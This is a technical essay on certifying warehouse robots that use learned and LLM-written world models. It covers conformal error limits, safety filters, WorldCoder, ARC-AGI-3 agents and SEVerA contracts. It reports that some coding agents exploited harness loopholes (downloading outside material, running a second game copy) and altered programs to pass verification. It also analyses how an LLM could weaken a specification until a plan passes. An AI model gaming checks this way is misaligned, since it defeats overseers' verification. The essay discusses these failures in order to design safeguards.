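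A second inequality bounds the new policy's real improvement from below by its improvement in the model minus a penalty for the model's error under both the old and new policies. This penalty can easily exceed the small improvement from a small update. If the robot takes each route half the time and shifts half a per cent towards the corridor, its discounted return rises by about 0.00008. Certifying even the direction of this change would require a weighted loss below about 0.00000002.

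The encoder guarantee is that states close together in the latent space have similar values under the new policy, which rules out the merged cells in the maze. But it allows exceptions, and with a weighted loss of 0.000013 and a tolerance of 0.1 in value, these can have a total probability of about 10 per cent. A forklift is in the shortcut much less often than that, so all of those moments could be exceptions.

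### Results in the maze and on Atari games

DeepSPI modifies PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits the size of updates by clipping. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set percentage, changing it further does not improve PPO's objective. DeepSPI subtracts the model's errors from the estimated benefit of each action before clipping, so the clipping also limits changes to the encoder. If the errors are instead added as separate losses, as with DeepMDP, training the encoder can push the policy well outside the permitted range.

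In the maze, PPO merged the last two cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. Both could use 256 latent states, so PPO did not merge the cells for lack of space. PPO missed an improvement, but its return never fell to −1.1, which is a risk under the theory. DeepSPI also used much tighter clipping than PPO's default, to match the theorem, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the small steps from that of the model losses.

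The larger test used 57 Atari games, with randomness added by repeating the previous action 30 per cent of the time and starting each episode after a random idle period. With eight runs per game, DeepSPI's aggregate scores were higher than those of PPO and of PPO with DeepMDP's losses. Its transition loss was on average 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). A run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

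The Atari runs do not meet the theorem's condition. The appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a clipping range of 0.1, so an action's probability could rise by 10 per cent before clipping took effect, about ten times the change the theorem permits. At a ratio of 1.1, the denominator in the bound is negative and the inequality gives no guarantee. Meeting the condition at that ratio would require a discount factor below 0.91, which would reduce a reward 20 steps away to less than a sixth of its value. Clipping also removes the incentive for larger changes without preventing them. The abstract describes the results as "retaining theoretical guarantees", but that is not true of the settings used for these scores. The Atari results support the weaker conclusion that training the encoder and the policy under a common restraint helps in practice.

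In these runs the policy still learned from real game experience, and the model was used to improve the representation. A variant called DreamSPI trained the policy on imagined trajectories, which is much closer to how a verifier or planner would use the model. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below both baselines. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this to the strict data requirements of learning a model only from fresh experience. In the 2026 agenda, Delgrange writes that there is still no practical algorithm that uses the world model to act under these guarantees.

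### A limit on the next prediction error

Small policy updates don't keep the error estimate valid when a new forklift starts using the corridor, because the theory behind *Deep SPI* assumes a fixed environment. The robot needs a separate way to notice that its model has become less accurate. At each step it predicts the next latent state, so it can encode the next observation and measure how far off the prediction was.

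Conformal prediction uses a record of such errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose the robot has recorded 99 errors and sorts them by size. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, so the chance that it exceeds the 90th smallest recorded error is at most 10 per cent. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that all 100, including the new one, are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Exchangeability fails if the robot takes the shortcut after recording errors only in the corridor, or if the floor becomes slippery.

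Adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops this requirement. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply it to the errors of a robot's world model. The method adjusts the limit after every step with the rule

α(next) = α(now) + λ · (target − miss)

Here "target" is the permitted share of misses, "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast α adjusts. The next limit is the 1 − α(next) quantile of the recorded errors. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.045 and each error within the limit raises it by 0.005.

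Suppose the robot's recorded errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres. At step 3 it reaches an oil spill, and from then on it slides 15 centimetres further than predicted at every step. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the robot keeps using its old record.

| Step | α | Limit (cm) | Error (cm) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9.0 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 0.105 | 8.95 | 7 | no |
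| 3 | 0.110 | 8.9 | 15 | yes |
| 4 | 0.065 | 9.35 | 15 | yes |
| 5 | 0.020 | 9.8 | 15 | yes |
| 6 to 11 | −0.025 to 0 | unlimited | 15 | no |
| 12 | 0.005 | 9.95 | 15 | yes |

When α reaches zero or less, the rule sets no limit, and the robot must assume it could end up anywhere. After step 12, the pattern settles into nine steps without a limit followed by one miss. The long-run share of misses is exactly 10 per cent, as promised, but the limit is useless at every step. If the robot added the new errors to its record, as Cao and Bansal's robot does, the limit would soon rise to 15 centimetres and become useful again.

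### What long-run coverage leaves open

The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference holds for any sequence of errors. After T steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(target, 1 − target) + λ) / (T · λ)

which is 19/T with the values above. For one 20-step trip the permitted difference is 0.95, so the guarantee is practically empty. It takes 1,900 steps, or 95 corridor trips, to bring the difference down to one percentage point.

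Even then, the guarantee covers the average over all steps, not the next step. A robot that takes the shortcut once in a thousand trips spends about one step in 2,000 there, so every prediction in the shortcut could miss and the overall share of misses would barely change. The rule also reacts only after an error has occurred. This is fine for an oil spill, where the first slide is a warning, but if the first large error in the shortcut is a collision with a forklift, the wider limit comes too late. To turn a limit on the distance between two latent states into a limit on the collision probability, a program must also check how bad the outcome could be anywhere within the distance limit.

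Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how an average can hide a blind spot. In their experiment, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. A filter checks each proposed action and brakes if the action seems likely to end in contact. They calibrated every filter to let through about 2 per cent of hazardous actions and varied only the latent state it used. The table also gives the share of reachable goals that the planner reached with each filter. Without a filter, it reached 72 per cent.

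| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards let through | Hazards caused by the block let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained to predict safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters meet the target, but the first practically cannot detect the block. It was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, where the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, and it made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The block is visible in the camera image, but the encoder discards it. The filter meets the target on average by being stricter about walls, which cause most of the hazards, so it also refuses many safe actions.

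For the warehouse, this suggests calibrating forklift hazards separately from shelf hazards, and probably giving the safety check its own encoder. However, with a separate encoder, 6 per cent of the planner's episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1 per cent or less for the other two filters, whose rates were lower partly because they stopped the planner so often. These results come from one simulated maze, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's own, so the 2 per cent target does not formally cover the planner's choices.

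### Detecting unfamiliar states

A robot can also try to recognise unfamiliar situations before it makes a large error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to diverge where training data are scarce. Their system, UNISafe, measures the part of this divergence that comes from missing data, separately from ordinary randomness. It treats high divergence as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known dangers.

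The filter was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. LatentSafe is a similar filter that ignores the model's uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as well | 54% | 18% | 28% |

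UNISafe halves the failure rate, but the arm still fails in one case out of five. UNISafe's conformal threshold comes only from familiar data, because nobody can collect a representative sample of unfamiliar states. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar states the system misses.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone where it travels one and a half times as fast as in training. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi, a rival method that checks whether successive safety estimates are consistent, showed no change for several steps because its estimates came from the same wrong model. The measured prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

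Their own filter uses this error directly, applying adaptive conformal inference to set a radius around the predicted latent state. It then searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety estimate, and if that estimate is too low, a fallback policy takes over. In 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the filter prevented many failures even when the camera images were out of date, twice as many as the best competing method in that condition. In another simulated task with modified conditions, UNISafe had fewer failures than the filter but often stalled before finishing.

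The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Cao and Bansal cap the radius so that the filter doesn't consider absurd states, and they set the cap from earlier trajectories. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on 45 per cent of steps, plus a start-up term, and holds with only 75 per cent probability. It also requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the cap brings back the assumption the adaptive rule was supposed to remove. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

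The two signals complement each other. The robot can use disagreement as a warning at the entrance of the shortcut, before it has made any error there. It can use prediction error to detect a change in the corridor, where the networks have plenty of old data and their predictions agree.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, give broader evidence that errors concentrate where data are scarce. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and derived three warning signals from it that need no labels:

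- the change in a predicted latent state when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- the instability of the prediction while the model is still computing it
- the spread of predictions when the model starts from different random noise

On 9,000 test sequences, all three signals rose with the actual error. Each signal is divided by the amount of motion in the scene, because motion would otherwise be mistaken for uncertainty. A warehouse monitor would need the same correction, or passing forklifts would set off false alarms.

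### What to do when the margin shrinks

A certificate's margin is the computed satisfaction probability minus both the allowance for model error and the required minimum. Suppose the robot must deliver without a collision with probability 0.95, and the model gives 0.98 for the corridor. If the model misplaces at most 0.001 of the probability at each step, the error over 20 steps is at most 0.02, which leaves a margin of 0.01. If the estimated error rises to 0.003 per step, the allowance becomes 0.06 and the guaranteed probability falls to 0.92, so the certificate is no longer valid, even though the robot may be driving as well as before.

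The right response depends on what changed. If a proposed policy update causes the drop, the system can reject the update and keep the old policy, whose certificate is still valid. If errors rise on a familiar route while the policy stays the same, the warehouse has changed. Rejecting updates then doesn't help, because the old policy's certificate is no longer valid either.

The robot can also plan fewer steps ahead, as Delgrange suggests. Over ten steps of the corridor, the collision probability is about 0.01 and the allowance is 0.03, so the robot can still certify that it will avoid a collision for those ten steps with probability 0.96. This helps it decide whether to continue to the next safe stopping place. It does not restore the guarantee for the whole delivery, because the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.92 after two such stretches.

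If even a short plan fails the check, a shield can switch to a fallback. The fallback needs its own justification, because in UNISafe and in Cao and Bansal's system it was trained inside the same world model that has just proved unreliable. Braking is a simpler fallback. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 simulated stops, and the ball never touched anything after coming to rest. But nothing else moves in that maze, whereas a robot that stops in the shortcut may be in a forklift's path.

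A robot can correct for some changes without a new model. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Stein Brito and McNamee, 2025) treats the world model's prediction as a target. When the robot deviates from it, a small controller adjusts the motor commands until the robot moves as predicted. In a simulated walker whose motors suddenly changed strength, this quickly recovered performance without changing the policy or the world model. The method seems attractive for a worn wheel, because it brings the robot's motion back towards the model that the verifier has checked, but it cannot correct for changes in things the robot doesn't control, such as how a forklift moves.

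For anything else the robot needs new data, and Hansen and Wang use their warning signals to choose which data to collect. The system imagines several trajectories, picks the one on which the model seems least reliable, and carries it out. This adapted their model to entirely new simulated environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. In the warehouse, the same rule would send the robot into the shortcut, which brings back the earlier problem of gathering data there safely.

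Some systems try to repair the prediction instead. *MEND* (2026) locates suspicious patches of a predicted scene and either moves them towards states that are valid under the model or logs them for later training. The log seems more useful for verification, because the correction may not restore a missing object. If the model leaves a forklift out of an aisle, the empty aisle is still a valid scene.

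The system should withdraw the certificate for the affected route while the robot collects data, rather than wait for proof that the route has become dangerous. Waiting for collisions is a slow and damaging way to detect a change. If the robot raises an alarm after three collisions in a block of 20 trips, the alarm will go off in fewer than 1 per cent of blocks at the corridor's normal collision rate of 2 per cent. But if the rate jumps to 15 per cent, the alarm will still miss the change in 40 per cent of blocks. Forklifts that appear where the model predicted an empty aisle provide evidence much earlier. Once the route has changed, earlier collision-free trips no longer count, and a single-state model of the aisle needs 59 new ones to certify a collision rate below 5 per cent.

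## Building models and plans at test time

Prediction errors can show that the robot's model no longer fits the warehouse, but they don't provide a new plan when a pallet falls across the corridor. Delgrange proposes that a language model write a small model of the new situation when this happens, and that a verifier check the model before the robot relies on it. The closest working systems, mostly built to play games, write their models in Python and test them against recorded experience.

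### One round for a blocked corridor

Suppose the robot is halfway along the corridor when it finds the pallet. It could return to the depot and take an outer aisle, a longer route where 3 per cent of past trips ended in a collision. The designer requires a delivery without a collision with probability at least 0.95. The language model receives the map, the formula and the latest observations, and writes this program in the input language of the model checker PRISM:

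```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 depot, 1 at the pallet, 2 bench, 3 crash
  s : [0..3] init 1;
  [corridor] s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [outer]    s=0 -> 0.97:(s'=2) + 0.03:(s'=3);
  [wait]     s=1 -> (s'=1);
  [stop]     s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "delivered" = s=2;
label "collision" = s=3;
```

Each command names an action, the states in which it is available, and its possible outcomes with their probabilities. The symbol s' stands for the next state. The query asks for the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy ¬collision U delivered:

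```
Pmax=? [ !"collision" U "delivered" ]
```

The answer is 0. The counterexample is a run in which the robot waits at the pallet forever, because the program gives it no other action there. This run contains no collision, but it violates the formula because the delivery never happens. The language model has forgotten that the robot can turn round, so it adds a command:

```
  [back]     s=1 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=3);
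```

The answer is now 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96, which meets the requirement. The best policy in this model is to go back and then take the outer aisle. The robot carries out this plan with its existing driving policies, and the next round starts from its new observations.

The formula stayed the same throughout. Delgrange writes that a blocked corridor invalidates part of the original specification, which the language model then revises, but this is true only if the specification mentions the corridor. Keeping routes out of the specification seems better, because an obstacle then changes the model and the plan but not the definition of success.

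### How a wrong program passes

The language model could also have repaired its draft by assuming that somebody will soon clear the pallet:

```
  [wait]     s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.099:(s'=2) + 0.001:(s'=3);
```

Under this rule, the way opens with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot drives on with the usual 1 per cent risk. The checker now returns 0.99, higher than the 0.96 for the correct repair, so a loop that keeps the draft with the highest satisfaction probability would keep the wrong model, even though the robot will wait forever if nobody is coming.

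Testing the rule against the robot's log can expose this mistake. If the rule were right, the pallet would still be there after 30 steps only about 4 per cent of the time, so the system should soon reject the rule. This test has to be separate because the PRISM query checks only the program.

Other mistakes take much longer to show up in the data. The robot estimated the 3 per cent risk in the outer aisle while forklifts were still using the corridor. If the pallet diverts them into the outer aisle and the risk there rises to 10 per cent, the true satisfaction probability is about 0.89, but the program still calculates 0.96. The robot can see that a path is blocked in one look, but it needs 59 trips without a collision to certify a collision rate below 5 per cent. A language model can therefore plausibly supply the structure of a new model at test time, but not reliable probabilities. The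 probabilities have to come from earlier measurements that still apply, or the program needs ranges wide enough to cover what nobody has measured.

The program also defines the labels. A draft that defines "collision" as something that never happens would remove every collision from the query. The system should insert the label definitions itself and reject any draft that changes them.

### WorldCoder and the preference for optimistic models

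*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early system that learns a world model as a program. GPT-4 writes two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The system tests them on recorded transitions and prompts GPT-4 to fix them using the transitions they get wrong. A planner then uses the program to choose actions.

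Many programs fit a short record, so WorldCoder also requires that the program contain some plan that reaches the goal. The agent tries the plan, and if it fails, the failure is a new counterexample. Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect planner needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, given the programs under consideration. If D is 40 and K is 5, the limit is 240 actions.

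They tested the system in three deterministic environments:

- In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent learned a usable model from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps for levels with two boxes. A language model that chose each move directly solved only 15 per cent of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned the rules of teleporters that the researchers had added to the game, so it was not just recalling Sokoban from its training data.
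- In Minigrid, it reused code from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.
- In AlfWorld, a simulated household, it wrote a model of more than 250 lines and typically solved a task in the first episode, after around 20 exploratory steps. It never succeeded without the preference for optimistic models.

This preference works well in a puzzle, where a failed plan wastes only a few moves. In the warehouse, it would favour a program in which the pallet soon disappears or one in which the shortcut is safe. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because D is finite only if the agent can reach every state from every other, and a robot that has wrecked itself can't get back to the depot. A warehouse robot could still use optimistic programs to decide what to investigate, as long as it acts on cautious programs.

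### Many small programs instead of one

A single program like WorldCoder's is hard to find when the environment has many interacting rules. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write hundreds of short programs, each describing one regularity. It turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution, raises it to the power of a learned weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product to add up to 1. It deletes programs with very low weights.

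Suppose one program predicts that a forklift will turn left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.62 for left and 0.2 × √0.4 = 0.13 for right, so after normalizing, the probability of a left turn is about 0.83. Because the model produces probabilities, it can describe random events, which WorldCoder can't.

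PoE-World was tested on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's when one of them reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected the first key.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
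| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learns much faster than the alternatives, but it still loses at Pong by a wide margin. In a separate test, its planner reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge in five of nine attempts. Its model of that game has more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and incorrectly lets the player fly. PoE-World still predicted the complete next observation correctly in only 31 per cent of random test frames, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. It also depends on a program that finds the objects in each image, and the researchers had to repair that program by hand for each game.

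In *One Life to Learn* (2025), Khan, Prasad and colleagues did without the demonstration. Their system, OneLife, gets a single episode in Crafter-OO, a survival game with random events and hostile creatures, and no goal or reward. A language model explores the game with instructions to discover as many of its rules as possible. A language model then writes a "law" for every change in the recorded states, with a condition and an effect, such as how a zombie moves when a player is near. Only laws whose conditions hold contribute to a prediction, so a law about zombies doesn't affect the prediction of how much wood the player has.

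In each test, the model ranks 7 to 11 candidate next states, of which one is the true state and the others have been altered to break the game's rules. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the true state's position, so a model that always ranks the true state first scores 1. The table's PoE-World baseline uses OneLife's exploration and laws but fits the weights with PoE-World's method.

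| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |
| PoE-World | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| OneLife without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |

OneLife learned from one episode of data and beat the PoE-World baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. This is clear progress, but OneLife ranked the true outcome first less than a fifth of the time, which is far too inaccurate to support a safety certificate. Khan and colleagues also used the model to simulate two plans in each of three tasks, such as crafting a sword before fighting zombies or attacking at once. The simulations favored the better plan in all three tasks, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

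Separate laws would still be useful to a warehouse robot. If forklifts start using a different aisle, the system can replace the law about forklifts and keep those about braking and steering. The verifier would have to check the combined model again, because a new law can change which states the robot reaches.

### Puzzle games without instructions

The most demanding recent test of this approach is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions they use, relative to people playing for the first time. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent.

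In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python model of each game. A checking program replays all the recorded actions in the model and compares every predicted screen with the real one. Another program carries out the agent's plans one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent. In earlier, less secure versions, one agent apparently downloaded outside material about its game, and another seems to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without penalty. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded those results.

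The follow-up *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the agent to measure how much the executable model contributes. The first had to keep only a written description of the game, although it could still run throwaway scripts. The second also had to maintain a model in code, the third also had to simplify that model regularly, and the fourth also had to check it by replay. The table gives their scores on the public games.

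| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

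Replay gave the best score in every row, but often by a small margin, and each version played each game only once. A stronger language model usually made a bigger difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay version used about three times as many price-adjusted tokens as the text version. Requiring code without any checks lowered the score in three of the four comparisons.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines a model written in code with a method for choosing informative experiments. Its agent records what each action has done to each type of object and looks for combinations whose effects are still uncertain. It scored 84 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 78 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8, while the same language models scored 0.5 and 1.5 per cent on their own. Without the uncertainty estimates, the Opus version scored 58 per cent and completed 12 games instead of 20. In the nine games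 where the two versions reached different levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both modelled more than 96 per cent of the effects they had seen, so the reduced version fell behind mainly because it had not tried the actions that would have revealed more effects.

OPINE-World also did better than WorldCoder when both used the same language model, GPT-6 Luna. It mastered all six Minigrid tasks in the comparison, while WorldCoder's planner ran out of its 24 hours of computing time on the fifth. Courtis and colleagues note that a model that agrees with past observations can still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited. The robot's model could therefore be wrong about forklifts in the shortcut, which the robot has never visited.

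General-purpose models have since nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent on a set of semi-private games in September 2026, using the standard test program, which lets a model keep notes. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a special set-up called a provider adapter, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with an adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Memory accounts for some of these differences. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model could retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

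Smaller open models score nearly as well. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The entry's agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and never train on the test games.

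These results weaken the case for using executable models to make agents more capable, since a strong agent can do very well with written notes. Executable models are still useful for verification, because a model checker can't compute a collision probability from notes. The Python programs would need further work before a checker could use them. They are mostly deterministic, and an exact replay test is unsuitable for a warehouse. If the true collision risk is 1 per cent, a program that predicts no collisions will pass the replay of most short records, while replay can't confirm a correct probabilistic program, which gives probabilities rather than a single outcome. The robot's system should instead compare how probable the whole record is under each program.

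### Contracts that hold whatever the language model writes

Checking the world model doesn't guarantee that a language model which chooses actions will follow the verified plan. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, address this by separating rules that an agent must always obey from a score that it should make as high as possible. A user supplies a condition Φ on the inputs, a condition Ψ that relates inputs to outputs, and a reward. The system then searches for the agent program f with the highest average reward, subject to

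for every input x: if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(x, f(x)) holds

The agent program may call language models, whose outputs are unpredictable. SEVerA therefore wraps each call in a guard with three parts: a contract for the output, a sampler that rejects outputs that break the contract, and a fallback that the verifier has proved always satisfies the contract. If the model never produces an acceptable output, the program uses the fallback.

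A language model might choose the robot's next aisle, under a contract that allows only certified aisles connected to the robot's current position. The fallback could be staying in a designated safe bay. If 30 per cent of the model's proposals meet the contract and the guard allows five independent attempts, the robot needs the fallback 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). If training raises the share to 60 per cent, this falls to 1 per cent. The contract holds in both cases, so training can make the robot more useful without weakening the guarantee.

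SEVerA builds agents in four stages. A planning model proposes the guarded calls, then uses them in a program written in Dafny or a similar language. The verifier checks that the program obeys the user's rules for all valid inputs and all possible settings of the language models' parameters, and returns errors for correction. Ordinary training then tunes those parameters to raise the reward. The system keeps a collection of verified agents, uses records of their behaviour to propose new ones, and returns the agent with the highest reward.

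Banerjee and colleagues tested it on four kinds of task and found no violations of the rules in any of them:

- In program verification, agents had to add the annotations that Dafny needs to prove a program correct. SEVerA succeeded on 97.0 per cent of the HumanEvalDafny problems, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best baseline. A rule prevented the agents from changing the original program, which agents in earlier work had done in order to pass the check.
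- In symbolic mathematics, agents turned word problems into expressions with a required structure. SEVerA got 66.0 per cent right on GSM-Symbolic, and the best method that restricts a model's output as it writes got 44.7 per cent.
- In customer service, agents had to follow an airline's rules on matters such as refunds and bookings. SEVerA completed 52.6 per cent of the tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and did better than Agent-C, a system with similar constraints, running on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier work had found that unconstrained agents broke such rules in 68 to 76 per cent of interactions.
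- In constrained symbolic regression, agents looked for a formula that fits noisy data and respects known facts about it, such as upper and lower bounds.

Hard rules did not reduce performance here. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the rules helped by eliminating bad programs early in the search. But the airline agent obeyed every rule and still failed nearly half its tasks, so an agent that commits no violations isn't necessarily useful.

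The guarantee covers only what the user's checking programs can evaluate. A contract can ensure that the robot enters only aisles on the certified list, but the list itself may be wrong. SEVerA has one important advantage over Delgrange's loop, in that the agent can't revise the user's rules.

### Reusing policies that a verifier has already checked

The PRISM program for the blocked corridor has only four states because each action stands for a long stretch of driving. This works only if the robot already has policies for those stretches and reliable estimates of their success rates. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni et al., 2025) describes a way to obtain both.

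The method divides an environment into rooms connected by a known map. Reinforcement learning produces policies for the individual rooms, small latent models, and statistical bounds on the policies' performance and the models' errors. A synthesis algorithm then selects a policy for each room so that the whole route satisfies the specification. The algorithm needs only the map and the properties of the room policies, not the detailed dynamics of every room.

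In the warehouse, one policy would drive back from the pallet to the depot, with an estimated success probability of 0.99, and another would cross the outer aisle, with 0.97. If each estimate could be too high by up to 0.005, the guaranteed probability for the whole trip is 0.985 × 0.965, or just over 0.95, so the plan meets the requirement. If each could be too high by up to 0.01, the guarantee falls to about 0.94 and the plan fails. When the corridor is blocked, the planner removes one connection from the map and solves the small problem again, without retraining any of the driving policies.

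A room's guarantee applies only under the conditions it was verified for. A policy verified for entering the corridor from the depot may not work when the robot starts at the pallet and faces the other way, so the designer has to certify a separate policy for turning round in the corridor before the robot needs it. Composing existing policies limits how much the language model has to generate, but the robot still has to check that their certificates apply.

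### How the loop can break down

Some of the inconsistencies Delgrange expects in generated programs are easy to catch, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1, but others can make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the collision risk in the outer aisle is now 10 per cent, and the language model adds a command with the new risk but doesn't delete the old one with 3 per cent. PRISM treats the two commands as a choice. Because the query is for the highest probability, the checker uses the old command and still returns 0.96 instead of 0.89. The system could prevent this by rejecting any program that gives two sets of outcomes for the same action in the same state.

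Checking can also become too slow. The four-state program takes almost no time to check, but a program that tracks ten forklifts, each in one of 20 places, has about ten trillion (20¹⁰) combinations of positions. Revising programs takes time as well. In Rodionov's experiments, half of the games took longer than 4 hours and 26 minutes, and one took more than 53 hours. A robot can't block an aisle for hours while a language model corrects its code, so it needs a safe place to wait and a time limit after which it asks a person for help.

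The most dangerous failure is weakening the specification until it is easy to meet. Suppose the only open route is the shortcut, which has a true probability of 0.85 of satisfying the specification, so every plan fails the required 0.95. If the language model can lower the requirement by 0.02 after each failed check, the shortcut will pass after five revisions, though each change looks minor. The language model could also replace "until" with "weak until", which a parked robot satisfies, or count reporting the pallet as delivering it.

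A program can recognise many legitimate revisions and accept them automatically. One kind makes the formula stricter, so that every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. Existing tools can check this by comparing the two automata. Another kind splits a task into parts that together imply the original. For example, "no collision until the depot" followed by "no collision until delivered" still forbids a collision anywhere on the trip and still requires a delivery. Before the robot moves, a person should have to approve any revision that permits a run the old formula ruled out or that lowers the required probability.

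## What the finished system would and would not guarantee about safety

Suppose that every part of Delgrange's design works, and that a person approves every change that loosens the specification. The safety claim for the warehouse robot is then one conditional sentence:

The finished system would guarantee that the robot satisfies the formula with at least the probability that the verifier computed, minus an allowance for the world model's error. This guarantee assumes that the formula expresses what people want, the labels are correct, the model's error stays within a known bound, the verifier is sound, the robot runs the policy that the verifier checked, and nothing relevant has changed since the last measurement.

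For a discounted formula, the sentence is about the formula's value instead of a probability. Each of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold, and the verifier's result is not evidence that any of them holds.

### Where the evidence for each condition comes from

Whether the formula expresses what people want is a matter of judgement. Example runs and altered outputs can expose a bad formula, but passing them doesn't prove that a formula is good. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A language model had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false step becomes provable. The paper also cites an agent that got 89.5 per cent of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5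 per cent were faithful to the original. Specification hacking makes such gaps more dangerous, because rewarding a learner for passing the check also rewards it for finding them. The best people to judge the robot's formula are those who bear the risk, including the workers in the aisles as well as the manager. Ammann includes research on how to elicit and combine their views about acceptable risk.

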